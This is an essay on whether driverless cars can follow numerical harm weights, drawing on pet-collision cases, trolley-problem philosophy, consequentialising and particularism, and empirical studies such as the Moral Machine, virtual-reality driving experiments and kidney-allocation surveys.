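A car that fails to slow down for a duck may not have detected it, may have detected it too late, or may have detected it and carried on because the software gave it little weight. In 2023 a Waymo car killed a small dog in San Francisco, and the company said that its system had recognised the dog but could not avoid it. These cases look the same to a bystander, and they can look the same in the formula too, because the software has to multiply the dog's weight by the probability that a dog is there. If the weight is 0.125 but the software estimates only a 1% chance that the grey shape ahead is a dog, the result is 0.00125. The car then behaves as it would if the dog were certain to be there but had a hundredth of the weight.

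One would need the car's records of what it identified, and with what confidence, to tell whether it failed to detect a dog or gave the dog a low weight. One could also test whether the car brakes for a clearly visible dog on an empty road, where braking poses almost no risk, and whether it still brakes when another car is close behind.

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, describes its difficulty with pets as one of detection. In October 2026, Tesla extended its robotaxi service in Austin from 10pm to 11pm. Musk said the main problem left to solve was avoiding pets that are hard to see at night, such as "grey kittens on grey tarmac in the dark". Tesla's cars rely on cameras, which need light and contrast. Popa (2026), in *Musk says Tesla's robotaxis still cannot reliably see pets at night*, points out that radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, do not need them. Waymo's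 newest cars carry both, but may still miss a cat under the bumper.

Detection and weighting are partly connected, however, because a company's decisions about which sensors to buy, how many examples of cats to use in training and how late to run its cars all reflect how much it cares about hitting animals. If Tesla keeps its cars off the road after 11pm to protect kittens, it gives them a positive weight and pays for it in lost fares. It might also be protecting its reputation. Gizmodo reported that after KitKat's death, Musk shared a post defending driverless cars as saviours of pets. A year later he called Waymo's cars "pet destroyers" (Price, 2026, *Elon Musk calls Waymo cars ‘pet destroyers’*).

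KitKat's death drew an enormous reaction for one cat. Neighbours built a shrine, and a city supervisor proposed letting local voters decide whether driverless cars could operate where they live. Yet human drivers kill hundreds of animals in San Francisco every year. The New York Times' *Waymo Was on a Roll in San Francisco* (2025) reports that the city's animal control agency had 12 other dead cats in its cooler that November, all probably hit by cars, and that none seemed to have drawn any attention. Human drivers had killed 43 people in the city the year before.

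This outrage doesn't show how much weight a cat should get. The 12 cats in the cooler presumably lost as much as KitKat did. People were angry because they knew him, because a company's first account didn't match the video, and in some cases because they already disliked driverless cars. The supervisor's complaint was that a human driver can get out, apologise and answer to the police. The passenger whose taxi hit the dog wasn't sure a human driver would have avoided it, but he wrote on Reddit that a person at the wheel would have reacted differently to the bump and the screams. No weight for the dog would address that complaint, because harm weights are used to choose between manoeuvres before a crash, and he was objecting to what the car did afterwards.

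## Moral reasons that are not amounts of harm

The taxi passenger was complaining about how a driver behaves, which is not an amount of harm. Ordinary moral judgement depends on many considerations other than the amount of harm. People often judge two acts differently even when both would leave the same victims with the same injuries, but a harm-weighting scheme has to give both the same score.

### Same harms, different judgements

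Philippa Foot devised two rescue cases in the 1980s. In both, you are driving to save five people who will soon drown at a beach. In the first, you hear of a sixth person elsewhere who will die unless you turn back. In the second, the sixth person is trapped on a narrow road, and you can reach the beach only by driving over him. In both cases, one person dies if you carry on and five die if you don't. Most people would carry on in the first case but not in the second. The distinction between killing and letting die is familiar from everyday life. As *Killing and letting die* (2001) points out, people who give nothing to famine relief may feel guilty, but they don't consider themselves murderers.

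A death can also be a means to an end or only a side effect. Kamm describes a doctor who gives a patient morphine for pain, certain that it will also cause death. Kamm counts this as a killing, but the doctor doesn't intend the death and would give the drug even if he thought the patient would survive. Similarly, someone who drinks to calm their nerves may foresee a hangover without intending it. If a second doctor gave the same dose because death would end the pain, the patient would suffer the same harm, but many people would judge that doctor more harshly.

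Something similar could happen on the road. Suppose a car with failed brakes can avoid five pedestrians only by entering a side lane, where it will kill the driver of a small car. If the lane is long enough for the runaway car to roll to a stop, the small car is merely in the way, but if the lane leads back to the pedestrians, only the collision saves them. Software could detect the difference by removing the small car from its model of the scene and checking whether the pedestrians would still survive.

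The dog's case provides a pair about carelessness. Suppose the person who would face the 5% risk is either a passer-by or the dog's owner, who has just let it off the leash beside a busy road. The expected harm is 0.05 × *s* in both cases, but it seems fairer to put the risk on the owner. (This has limits, since nobody deserves a broken spine for dropping a leash, and a car can't easily tell whether she dropped it or the dog broke free.)

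If a man can pull only one of two children out of a burning car and both are strangers to him, he may save either. But if one child's parents have hired him to look after her, he should presumably save her, although the other child has just as much to lose. A father would have a similar reason to save his own child, but a scheme of harm weights could partly explain that reason by counting his grief.

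Someone who thinks only harm matters can call all these reactions mistakes. Anyone else needs numbers that differ within each pair, and a multiplier is the obvious way to get them. Suppose a death you cause counts *k* times as much as one you fail to prevent. If *k* is 10, you shouldn't drive over the trapped man to save five people, but you should do it to save eleven. If *k* is infinite, you shouldn't drive anywhere, because every trip carries some risk of killing someone. Carelessness is easier to include. If harm to the careless owner counts half, the car should spare the dog when the dog's harm weight exceeds 0.025 × *s*.

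Numerical harm weights can't capture duties to particular people. Suppose two childminders reach a burning car with two children inside, one in each childminder's care. Each childminder should save the child in their own care, but no single pair of weights for the children gives both childminders the right answer.

### The default in the hospital

Beckers and colleagues try to handle one famous case without a multiplier. Billy, who is healthy, is walking past a hospital where five patients will die unless each gets a different organ. Maximising expected utility seems to favour kidnapping Billy and taking his organs, since that would save five lives at the expense of one. They respond by taking everyone's current state of health as the default, so that harvesting the organs harms Billy and leaving him alone harms nobody.

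The paper's definition doesn't quite give that result. Leaving Billy alone causes the patients' deaths, because they would have lived if the hospital had operated, so whether it harms them depends on the default. The table gives death a utility of 0, serious illness 0.3 and full health 1.

| Default for the five patients | Harm from taking Billy's organs | Harm from leaving Billy alone |
|---|---|---|
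| Dying of their illness (0) | 1 | 0 |
| Alive but ill, as they are now (0.3) | 1 | 1.5 |
| Cured (1) | 1 | 5 |

Billy is safe only if the patients' default is below 0.2. So their "current state" must include that they are about to die, whereas Billy's is a healthy life.

Yet Beckers and colleagues reject a similar default, no treatment, when they criticise Richens and colleagues. They prefer being cured as the default because effective treatments exist. Transplants are effective too, so the same reasoning would make taking Billy's organs the less harmful option. The difference is presumably that patients have a claim to ordinary medicine but not to Billy's heart. That is a good reason to choose the lower default, but it is also most of the moral case against taking his organs, so choosing the default already requires the moral judgement that the calculation was supposed to produce.

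One defence of this is that a default should reflect what people are entitled to, and that stating the default openly shows where people disagree. But then we need to know what people are entitled to before we can measure how much they are harmed. Beckers and colleagues hope that someone will eventually combine harm and blame in a full theory of moral responsibility, and entitlements might fit better in that theory than in the default.

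They also suggest treating Billy as a group of one and adding their penalty for harming any group disproportionately. This works only if leaving him alone harms nobody. If being cured is the default, each patient is also a group of one who suffers far more than average. Both options then incur the same penalty, and killing Billy has the lower total, at 1 plus the penalty against 5 plus the penalty.

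Foot had compared a surgeon in this position with the driver of a runaway trolley who can steer away from five people and towards one. Both would kill one person and save five, but most people think that only the driver may do so. Foot's explanation was that the surgeon must either kill one person or let five die, and killing is worse, whereas the driver will kill somebody either way. In *The Trolley Problem* (1985), Judith Jarvis Thomson objected that a bystander may also divert the trolley by throwing a switch, although the bystander would be killing one person instead of letting five die.

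A default based only on people's condition can't separate the trolley case from Foot's beach case. The five people on the track are healthy, so their deaths count in full and the driver should turn, which is the usual answer. But the five swimmers at the beach are healthy too, so under the same default you should drive over the trapped man to save them. If we instead treat the swimmers as already doomed, we have no obvious reason not to treat the people on the track the same way.

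### Rewriting a moral view as a ranking

A more ambitious reply is that any moral view, whatever reasons it contains, can be rewritten as a ranking of outcomes, which philosophers call consequentialising. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing*, an outcome here includes everything that would be true if someone performed the act, including the act itself. A view that says breaking promises is wrong can therefore rank outcomes in which someone breaks a promise lower. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* represents an absolute ban on lying by having each person assign infinite disvalue to her own lies.

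The words "her own" matter because the ranking has to differ from person to person. Suppose Abe can prevent Bert and Carl from breaking their promises only by breaking one himself. Most people think he shouldn't, even though two broken promises are worse than one. To get that answer, the rewritten theory must rank Abe's broken promise as worse than the other two from his point of view, but better from a bystander's. Defenders say this makes sense because each of us has a special responsibility for what we do.

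A moral theory can be turned into a ranking of outcomes mechanically, by placing the outcomes of all permissible acts above those of the impermissible alternatives. This method starts from the verdicts about which acts are permissible, so it can't be used to find them. It can still be useful. Lazar rewrites a theory that covers known outcomes in order to work out, using decision theory, what it implies when outcomes are uncertain, and a carmaker could do the same.

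Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, shows that not every moral view can be rewritten as a consequentialist one. Brown counts a theory as consequentialist if there is exactly one complete ranking of possible worlds such that an act is right when its outcome ranks at least as high as the outcome of every alternative, and wrong otherwise. Brown proves that a theory meets this definition only if it satisfies three conditions.

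| Condition | What it requires | A view that violates it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent neutrality | Two people choosing between the same outcomes may choose the same ones | You must not kill one innocent person, even to stop someone else from killing two |
| No moral dilemmas | At least one option is always permissible | Violating a right is always wrong, and sometimes every option violates one |
| Dominance | If X is right and Y is wrong in one choice, Y is never right when X is available | An option is good enough if it produces at least 80% of the well-being of the best one |

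In the last example, suppose the options produce 100, 80 and 120 units of well-being. The cut-off is 96, which is 80% of the best option, so the option producing 100 is acceptable and the one producing 80 is not. If the 120 is replaced with 60, the cut-off falls to 80, and the option producing 80 becomes acceptable even though the 100 is still available. Voorhoeve's version of limited aggregation also violates dominance, because adding the option of saving a life can reverse the choice between preventing paraplegia and saving fingers.

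Consequentialisers can reply to the problem of agent neutrality by giving each person a separate ranking, as in Abe's case. Brown answers that everyone would then have something different to maximise, rather than a single shared good. On dilemmas, the philosopher James Dreier thinks theories that imply them are implausible anyway, while others would allow circular rankings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes that someone who only wants a better form of consequentialism doesn't have to reproduce every verdict of a rival theory.

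Even a successful rewriting would do little to support harm weights. A harm-weighting scheme needs harms that can be added together and probabilities to multiply them by, but the rewriting produces a ranking of whole worlds, which doesn't guarantee either. Brown follows G. E. Moore in warning that the value of a whole may not be the sum of the values of its parts, and assumes for simplicity that each act has one definite outcome.

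A rewritten theory may also give the wrong explanation. Suppose the mafia will kill five strangers unless you kill a sixth. Christopher Howard argues that a consequentialiser has to say you shouldn't kill because you ought to prefer keeping your own hands clean. He thinks the real reason is the value of the person you would kill. Defenders reply that respect for that person can make the preference right. This is a fair reply, but it makes respect the source of the ranking. Similarly, someone injured by a car would want to know why the carmaker's ranking was justified, and the ranking itself couldn't explain that.

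### Factors that matter only in some cases

James Rachels used another matched pair to argue that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath to get an inheritance. Jones plans to drown his own young cousin for the same reason, but the boy slips and hits his head, and Jones watches him drown. Jones seems just as bad as Smith. Rachels concluded that although killing is usually worse than letting die, something else must explain why.

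Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, rejects this inference. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* summarises the objection, Rachels assumes that if a factor matters at all, it must make a difference in every pair of cases that differ only in that factor. But in other pairs, such as Foot's rescues, killing seems far worse than letting die. If a single pair were enough to settle the matter, killing would be both worse and no worse than letting die. Kagan traces the mistake to the idea that the moral status of an act is the sum of separate contributions from each factor, and asks why the factors should be added instead of, say, multiplied.

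To see what multiplication could do, suppose someone is running towards a hidden pit, and you can either push them in or fail to warn them. The numbers are invented and measure how wrong each act is.

| Who is running | Failing to warn them | Pushing them in |
|---|---|---|
| An innocent jogger | 1 | 6 |
| An attacker with a knife, whom you can't otherwise stop | 0 | 0 |

Pushing adds 5 to the score for the jogger and nothing to the score for the attacker, so no fixed addition fits both. Multiplying by 6 fits both, since six times zero is zero. But the same multiplier would make Smith six times as bad as Jones. To avoid that, the formula needs an exception, perhaps for people who want the victim dead.

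Jonathan Dancy thinks such exceptions are everywhere. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, he defends the view that moral thought doesn't depend on principles. He argues that a feature that counts in favour of one act may count for nothing in another case, or even count against it. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to believe it is red, but if you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red, it is a reason to believe the thing is blue. Wiping the sweat from a torturer's brow may be considerate, but that is no reason to do it.

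Generalists, who think morality depends on principles, can reply by making the principles more complicated. A promise might give you a reason to act only if what you promised was not immoral and nobody forced you to make it. Dancy answers that this confuses reasons with the conditions that let them operate. The fact that nobody forced you, for example, is not itself a reason to keep your promise. This may be true, but it doesn't show that a formula would give wrong answers, because a formula can include a condition whether or not that condition counts as a reason.

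Generalists also point out that the effect of context can follow a simple rule. Kant, for example, arguably thought that making someone happy is a reason to act only when morality permits it. *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a challenge to particularists from the philosopher Selim Berker. He argues that if no finite rule combines the reasons in a case into a verdict, it becomes unclear what it means for a reason to count in favour of anything. Driving software has to be finite, so it will follow some finite rule whether generalists or particularists are right.

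### When the weights stop being fixed

A richer formula can therefore include interactions between factors, but it gradually loses the simplicity that made fixed weights attractive. If each of the four distinctions from the matched pairs is treated as a yes-or-no question, a scheme with one multiplier per distinction needs only four extra numbers. If every combination can have its own effect, the scheme needs 16 numbers, and with ten distinctions it would need 1,024. Each kind of victim might need a separate set of numbers.

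At the extreme, one could list every possible situation with its correct verdict. Most philosophers accept that no two situations can differ morally without differing in some other way, so such a list should exist in theory. But generalists and particularists mostly agree that it wouldn't count as a moral principle, because it would be full of irrelevant details and explain nothing. It would also be useless to a carmaker, who would have to know every verdict before writing it.

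If the dog owner's weight depends on whether she dropped the leash and whether she was in the car, it is no longer fixed, but the scheme may still follow a simple rule. "Halve the weight of any adult who caused the danger" is easy to state and test. Designers could set the numbers using some combinations of factors, then check whether people accept the results for the combinations they left out. If every new combination needs its own correction, the designers are only recording people's judgements case by case.

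Under Voorhoeve's principle, the importance of one person's harm depends on what is at stake for everybody else. A programmer can still write a function for that, but the function can't score each harm separately and add up the results.

### How people judge ordinary driving

In *Goodness behind a wheel*, Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026) tested how much some of these other factors matter in ordinary traffic. They analysed answers from 457 academics who had submitted work to a bioethics journal. Each judged two scenes, one with a mother driving her child to school and one with a man taking a cat to the vet. About half read descriptions and the rest watched computer-generated videos.

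The researchers varied the driver's character, whether the driver followed a traffic rule, and whether there was a collision. The mother, for example, was either caring or abusive, and she either stopped at a yellow light or sped up to beat the red. Her child either arrived at school on time or missed school because of a minor crash. Participants rated how morally acceptable the driver's action was, from 1 to 10. The table shows how many points higher the average rating was for the good version of each factor.

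| Factor | All participants | Text | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good character | 2.39 | 1.06 | 3.72 |
| Following the rule | 0.14 | −1.37 | 1.66 |
| No collision | 1.05 | 1.97 | 0.13 |

Overall, character had more than twice the effect of the outcome. The video group rated drivers almost the same whether or not they crashed, with a difference of 0.13 that was not statistically significant. Following the rule raised ratings in the videos but lowered them in the text, so the effects nearly cancelled out. An earlier study with the same texts and a similar sample did not find this reversal, and Cecchini and colleagues have no compelling explanation for it. They suggest that readers may have seen the violations as minor breaches of convention.

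This is a problem for deriving weights from such ratings, because a designer who used the text would weight avoiding a collision about 15 times as heavily as one who used the videos. By contrast, the ethicists' theoretical commitments made no detectable difference, as those who leaned towards consequentialism were not significantly more sensitive to the collision than the others.

In a second study, students with no formal background in moral philosophy watched scenes on a 360-degree screen. Each judged 15 videos, and the researchers analysed answers from 146 students. New scenes included a cow crossing the road in front of a man driving his pregnant wife to hospital, and a driver who has to give way to an ambulance on a narrow mountain road. When students rated what they personally found acceptable, good character raised ratings by 3.27 points, following the rule by 0.88 and avoiding a bad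 outcome by 0.73. Their estimates of what society would accept showed the same pattern. Rule-following had the expected effect this time, as it did in the ethicists' videos.

The large effect of character is weaker evidence against harm weights than it looks. The videos in the first study opened with a parent abusing a child or a man being violent to a stray dog. These acts are harms too, and participants may have been reacting to them when they rated the driving. Cecchini and colleagues acknowledge that such strongly drawn characters may have exaggerated the effect, and suggest using subtler cues, such as driving style.

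The stakes were also low. On the official US scale, a minor injury counts as only 0.003 of a death, so under a harm-weighting scheme a small bump should matter very little. The weak effect of the outcome in the videos is therefore no evidence that people would overlook a death. Participants were also judging human drivers after the event, and a driver's character may matter more in that judgement than in deciding where a car should steer. Cecchini and colleagues plan to test people in the driver's position, and say future research should compare these everyday scenes with life-and-death ones.

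## How well fitted weights predict people's choices

Choices between two unavoidable collisions are much easier to predict than ratings of ordinary driving. In the experiment behind the case of the dog and the 5% risk, Sütfeld and colleagues predicted more than 90% of choices using one number for each possible victim.

### The driving experiment

The 105 participants each wore a virtual reality headset that put them at the wheel of a car on a suburban road. Two obstacles appeared out of fog, one in each lane, and participants chose a lane with the arrow keys but could not brake. The 17 obstacles included objects, animals, people and groups, and sometimes one lane was empty. Participants had 4 seconds to choose in the slow condition and 1 second in the fast one, and made nine choices in each.

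The researchers compared three models of these choices:

- The pairing model has a separate number for each of the 153 possible pairs, so it can represent someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.
- The obstacle model has one number for each obstacle, which makes it a value-of-life scale.
- The cluster model has one number for each of five categories: an empty lane, objects, animals, humans, and groups of humans and animals.

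All three are logistic regressions, which turn a score into a probability. In the obstacle model, leaving aside two terms for the lanes, the formula is:

chance of sparing X rather than Y = 1 / (1 + e^(−(value of X − value of Y)))

With 4 seconds to choose, the boy's value was 2.76 and the man's was 2.12. The difference of 0.64 gives a 65.5% chance of sparing the boy. The researchers tested each model on choices they had not used to fit it.

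| Model | Numbers to fit, including two for the lanes | Correct predictions, 4 seconds | Correct predictions, 1 second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairing | 155 | 89.3% | 78.8% |
| Obstacle | 20 | 91.6% | 80.8% |
| Cluster | 7 | 91.2% | 80.5% |

Sütfeld and colleagues conclude that a one-dimensional scale adequately captures decisions of this kind. The comparison with the pairing model is weak evidence for that, because they had only 909 choices in each condition, or about six per pair. Estimates based on six choices will often reflect chance, so the pairing model might not predict choices better even if people's real preferences are too complicated for a single scale.

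Distinguishing a boy from a man, or a dog from a goat, improved the predictions by less than half a percentage point over the cluster model, or about four choices out of 909. The predictions were right mostly because people spared humans over animals and animals over objects. Knowing the car's starting lane helped more than those finer distinctions. It raised the cluster model's accuracy from 86.4% to 91.2%, because people facing two similar obstacles tended to stay in the lane where they started.

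The researchers also excluded three participants who had chosen the opposite of the model's prediction more than half the time. These people may have misunderstood the task, but the same rule would exclude anyone who sincerely preferred animals to people. Keeping the three participants would have lowered the accuracy by no more than about three points.

A few results don't fit a single scale. With 4 seconds to choose, the pairing model ranked the goat above the boar and the boar above the deer, but the deer above the goat. Random choices among the three animals would produce a cycle like this about a quarter of the time. The obstacle model gave the man a slightly higher value than the woman and predicted that drivers would hit him in 41.8% of direct comparisons, but they hit him in four of the five. If the prediction was right, four or more hits in five would happen by chance about one time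 in ten. Sütfeld and colleagues treat the mismatch as a lead for later research.

### What the coefficients measure

The model's predictions depend only on the differences between fitted values. The boy's 2.76 is 1.3 times the man's 2.12, but adding 10 to every value would reduce this ratio to about 1.05 and leave every prediction unchanged. The ratio therefore does not mean that drivers valued the boy 1.3 times as much as the man.

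The differences between fitted values measure how consistently people choose, and someone can choose consistently whether they value one life slightly more than another or far more. Suppose a person has a weight of 1, and one driver gives a dog a weight of 0.5 while another gives it 0.0001. When the dog and the person would both certainly die, both drivers save the person every time, so the experiment records identical choices. If the person faced only a 5% risk of death, the first driver would save the dog and the second would run it over. Every collision in the experiment was certain, so the fitted values can't show which choice a driver would make at a 5% risk.

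The empty lane is a poor zero point for comparing harm weights, even though driving into it harms nobody. Its position depends mainly on how often people press the wrong key, because almost nobody hits an obstacle on purpose when the other lane is free. Dividing the dog's distance from the empty lane by the person's distance would therefore give a ratio that varies with the error rate. People pressed the wrong key in 2.8% of the relevant trials with 4 seconds and in 12% with 1 second. By the model's formula, those error rates correspond to gaps of about 3.5 and 2 between the obstacle and the empty lane. The whole range of values also shrank by half under time pressure, although a shorter time limit presumably doesn't make anyone's life less valuable.

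The predictions are also ambiguous because the researchers pooled everyone's choices. A 65.5% chance of sparing the boy could mean that each driver wavers, or that about two thirds of drivers would always spare the boy and the rest would always spare the man. A carmaker would want to know whether drivers are unsure or divided.

Estimating an exchange rate between a dog's life and a person's risk of death requires finding the risk at which people switch from saving the dog to protecting the person. If drivers saved the dog when the person's risk of death was 4% and protected the person when it was 6%, the dog's weight would be about 0.05. The surveys on risk described earlier varied the danger but did not include dogs. *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* (Pucci and Gagliardi, 2025) reviews 29 papers, including an experiment in which 40 drivers were more willing to save others when their own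 chance of survival was higher. That at least confirms that probability matters to drivers. Sütfeld and colleagues sensibly suggest adding the probability of injury to their regression, but this requires new choices in which that probability varies.

### From what drivers do to what cars should do

The philosopher Geoff Keeling (2017), in *Commentary*, raised two objections to basing a car's ethics on this experiment. The researchers believe that no ground truth in our moral intuitions applies across contexts, which Keeling reads as particularism. They infer this from the way people's intuitions change with the situation. Keeling's first objection is that intuitions could vary while the correct principles stayed the same.

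Keeling's second objection is about deriving an "ought" from an "is". Drivers spare the boy, but it does not follow that a car should. The researchers could avoid this objection by claiming that people's snap judgements determine what is right in a collision, but they would have to defend that claim, and Keeling doubts that they can. Unlike drivers, programmers have time to think, so he thinks they should start from one of our best moral theories, such as utilitarianism or contractualism.

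Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2018) reply to the first objection in *Response* that their argument doesn't depend on particularism. They argue that if intuitions vary with context, anyone who wants to know people's intuitions about driving should study them in driving. This is right about method, but it doesn't support their original paper's stronger claim about what engineers ought to do, which is that a car's ethics should be based on human decisions made in the same context.

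They respond to the criticism about snap judgements by pointing to the agreement among participants who had 4 seconds, which suggests that critical thinking had not broken down. But people can also agree on a prejudice, and 4 seconds is far less than the months a programmer has. The original paper itself concluded from the 1-second trials that humans are badly equipped to make moral decisions quickly.

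Sütfeld and colleagues' best reply is that moral theories don't include numerical weights. Philosophers disagree about which theory is correct, and even utilitarianism, under which a car should minimise harm, has no objective measure of harm. Sütfeld and colleagues therefore propose using fitted values only as a starting point, which engineers can change to comply with the law or a moral theory. In Germany, engineers could remove the differences in weight between people and keep the difference between people and animals.

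Dividing the work this way would be reasonable if the fitted values were the right kind of numbers, but the experiment shows only that drivers put the person first.

### The Moral Machine

The largest collection of such choices comes from the Moral Machine, a website that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology launched in 2016. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) report 39.6 million decisions by people in 233 countries and territories. The site shows a driverless car that must kill one of two groups of pedestrians or passengers. Each group has one to five members, which can include babies, doctors, criminals, dogs and cats. Users see 13 dilemmas in each session, nearly all drawn from a set of about 26 million.

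The researchers varied nine factors at once and estimated how much each one shifted users' choices, averaged over all the others. The three strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more characters over fewer, and the young over the old. The effect of age was 0.49, meaning that young characters' chance of being spared was 49 percentage points higher than old characters'. In a direct choice between the two, that means sparing the young about three times in four. Users also favoured women, the fit and people of high status, but less strongly.

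Some of the results for single characters would be hard to defend if a car acted on them. Users spared a lone dog slightly more often than a lone criminal, although these rates are averages over many pairings, not direct choices between the two. The preference for humans over pets was much weaker in a group of countries that includes most of Latin America. The preference for the young was weaker in a group that includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. Differences between individuals, such as income and religion, had little effect by comparison.

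An average effect of this kind is also not a weight, because it depends on which cases the site shows. A user might always save the larger group and consider age only when the groups are equal in size. Age will then seem important if the site often shows equal groups and unimportant if it rarely does, though the user's principles are the same. The site also could not measure how little a dog counts. The most lopsided case it could generate sets five dogs against one person, so if a user always saves the person, we can infer only that a dog's weight is below one fifth of a person's.

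Awad and colleagues acknowledge that their users were self-selected and may not represent their countries. Their scenarios also made every death certain and identified every character perfectly, but no real car could have that certainty. Critics have focused instead on the requirement that users favour somebody.

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain how cars should be programmed. Most of those who had to choose between men and women chose to save women (87.7%). Among those who were also given the option of treating the two equally, 97.9% chose it. Equal treatment was the most common answer to every question except the one about numbers, where most people still wanted cars to save the larger group. About 80% wanted cars to treat children and elderly people equally, which contradicts one of the Moral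 Machine's three main findings.

In a published reply to Bigman and Gray, the Moral Machine's researchers pointed out that the first two options mentioned killing and the third did not. It would be equally accurate to describe equal treatment as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately. Bigman and Gray had tried a more neutral wording in a second study, and support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions. Support remained high on some questions, including the one on gender, where it was 92.6%.

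The reply also reports that 585,531 users of the site used sliders to state how much each factor should matter, with the middle position indicating equality. Most still favoured the young. On social status, the most common answer was equality, although the same users' choices had favoured people of high status. Each slider started at a position estimated from the user's earlier choices, which may have encouraged users to leave it close to that position.

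A designer could find a majority for ignoring age or for saving children, depending on how she asked the question. The preferences for saving humans over pets and for saving more people seem to depend less on the method. Bigman and Gray did not ask about pets, but respondents using the sliders strongly preferred to save humans, and respondents favoured saving more people under both methods.

People may also have no preference. Tolmeijer, Arpatzoglou and colleagues (2023), in *Trolleys, crashes, and perception*, gave 406 people simpler dilemmas with the option of stating no preference, which they chose in 18.9% of cases. Nothing about the scenarios predicted when people would choose it, so one can't remove a few hard cases from a forced-choice survey and trust the remaining answers.

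### Virtual reality and text

The driving experiment put people at the wheel, whereas the Moral Machine showed them simple drawings. This difference might have affected their choices, as it affected the ratings of ordinary driving. In *How does the method change what we measure?*, Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues (2019) tested this directly. In their first study, 85 people saw the same kinds of dilemma as text and as realistic scenes, either in a headset or on an ordinary screen. In the second, 93 people made all their choices in a headset, sometimes with less than 2 seconds to respond.

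People's choices were mostly similar across the conditions. They spared children about 90% of the time, women about 60% and the elderly about 10%. Realism had its clearest effect in the second study, where participants valued elderly people more highly in realistic scenes than in text. The word "elderly" may make age more prominent than a figure by the road does, but some participants also said they had trouble telling the elderly figures from the younger adults. Extreme time pressure weakened the preference for the young, either because people made more mistakes or because it interrupted their thinking.

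This agreement makes it more likely that cheap surveys measure the same thing as expensive simulations, at least for dilemmas about driving. Results from the two methods can differ widely for other dilemmas, such as the footbridge case, in which one can save five people from a runaway trolley only by pushing a man off a bridge into its path. Pucci and Gagliardi describe an experiment in which 70% pushed him in virtual reality, while only 20% approved of doing so in a survey. Weights fitted to the survey would have poorly predicted what people did in virtual reality.

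The usual results for driving can also fail to hold in a more demanding simulation. Pucci and Gagliardi report that when 32 drivers had 2 seconds and poor visibility, only 43% of those choosing between one pedestrian and five saved the five. Eye tracking showed that the drivers rarely looked to the side, so they may have cared about numbers as much as anyone else but not seen how many people were there.

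The 2017 and 2019 results from Sütfeld's group give another reason not to treat coefficients as measures of how much a life is worth. On a log-odds scale, the gap between the boy and the man was 0.64 in 2017, while the coefficients for young victims in the two 2019 studies were 9.5 and 8.1. The later analysis allowed for differences between participants instead of pooling them, and the samples and scenes also differed, so the more than tenfold increase doesn't mean that children had become more than ten times as valuable.

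### Whether people's weights are stable

A weight is useful for prediction only if people keep choosing as they did when researchers measured it. The most detailed recent evidence concerns kidney allocation. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 Americans about who should receive a kidney when only one is available. The interviewers asked which facts about patients mattered, then had each person decide between two patients in three cases and explain their reasoning as they went.

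Many participants said that giving each fact a weight and adding up the weights came close to how they decided. When the interviewers asked for the weights, they could say which facts mattered more but not by how much. Their explanations also departed from simple addition in several ways:

- Half of them used thresholds or other non-linear rules. One counted having children as a yes-or-no matter, because a child's loss of a parent is enormous whether there is one child or two.
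- Some let one fact change the importance of another, so that a patient's children mattered only if they were young.
- Some ignored small differences, or went down a list of priorities until they reached a fact that separated the patients.

Four of the 20 people changed their minds about what mattered while talking. One had said that a patient's ability to work was irrelevant, then used it as a sign of how good life after the transplant would be. Six were unsure of some of their decisions, and some said that more information might change their minds.

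A formula can still predict most choices. If all the relevant facts favour the same patient, someone who follows a list of priorities and someone who adds up weights will both choose that patient. They disagree when the facts conflict, which is when one would want a formula. A formula can include thresholds and interactions, but the participants differed so much that each might need a separate one.

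*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, measured how often people contradict themselves. Participants completed up to five sessions over as much as two weeks. In each session they saw 60 pairs of kidney patients and chose one patient from each pair. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session. The 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions changed their response to the same pair between 6% and 20% of the time on average, depending on the pair. They were less consistent about pairs that involved more trade-offs. More than 1,400 people had started the study, and those who stayed and passed the attention checks were presumably more careful than the rest.

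Inconsistency limits how accurate any set of fixed weights can be. If someone picks the same patient 80% of the times she sees a pair, a fixed prediction for that pair can be right at most 80% of the time. As expected, when the researchers trained models on each person's choices, one type of model made errors 16 percentage points more often for the least stable group than for the most stable one. Its error rate for the least stable group also tended to rise as more time passed after the choices it was trained on.

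Some of the changes were systematic, with some participants relying on fewer facts as the sessions went on. They may have been tired, or they may have worked out what they really cared about. A designer can't tell which from a record of choices, but should ignore the effects of fatigue and respect a change of mind that comes from reflection. Averaging the sessions would be sensible if a participant was tired, but if they had changed their mind, it would mix their considered view with one they had given up.

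These studies asked members of the public about hypothetical patients, so they do not show that weights for road users are equally unstable. The drivers in the 2017 experiment made only nine choices in each condition, and the published accuracy does not measure whether they would have made the same choices a week later.

### Preferences that a single choice cannot reveal

Even someone whose answers never change might be unable to express some preferences by choosing between two victims. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, analyse people who have several priorities for how a decision rule should work. One of these might be proportionality, meaning that the rule shouldn't impose too much of the total harm on one group. Suppose a woman wants a fleet of cars to spread risk fairly between cyclists and drivers. When she answers a survey question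 about whether a car should hit a particular cyclist or a particular driver, her choice depends on whom the fleet hits in its other crashes, which she doesn't know.

Flanigan and Si prove that standard models of paired choices, which are closely related to the obstacle model, correspond to a special case in which this problem doesn't arise. Some priorities of this kind can't be detected from single comparisons, however many are collected. A manufacturer could therefore fit the woman's answers perfectly and still build a fleet that she considered unjust.

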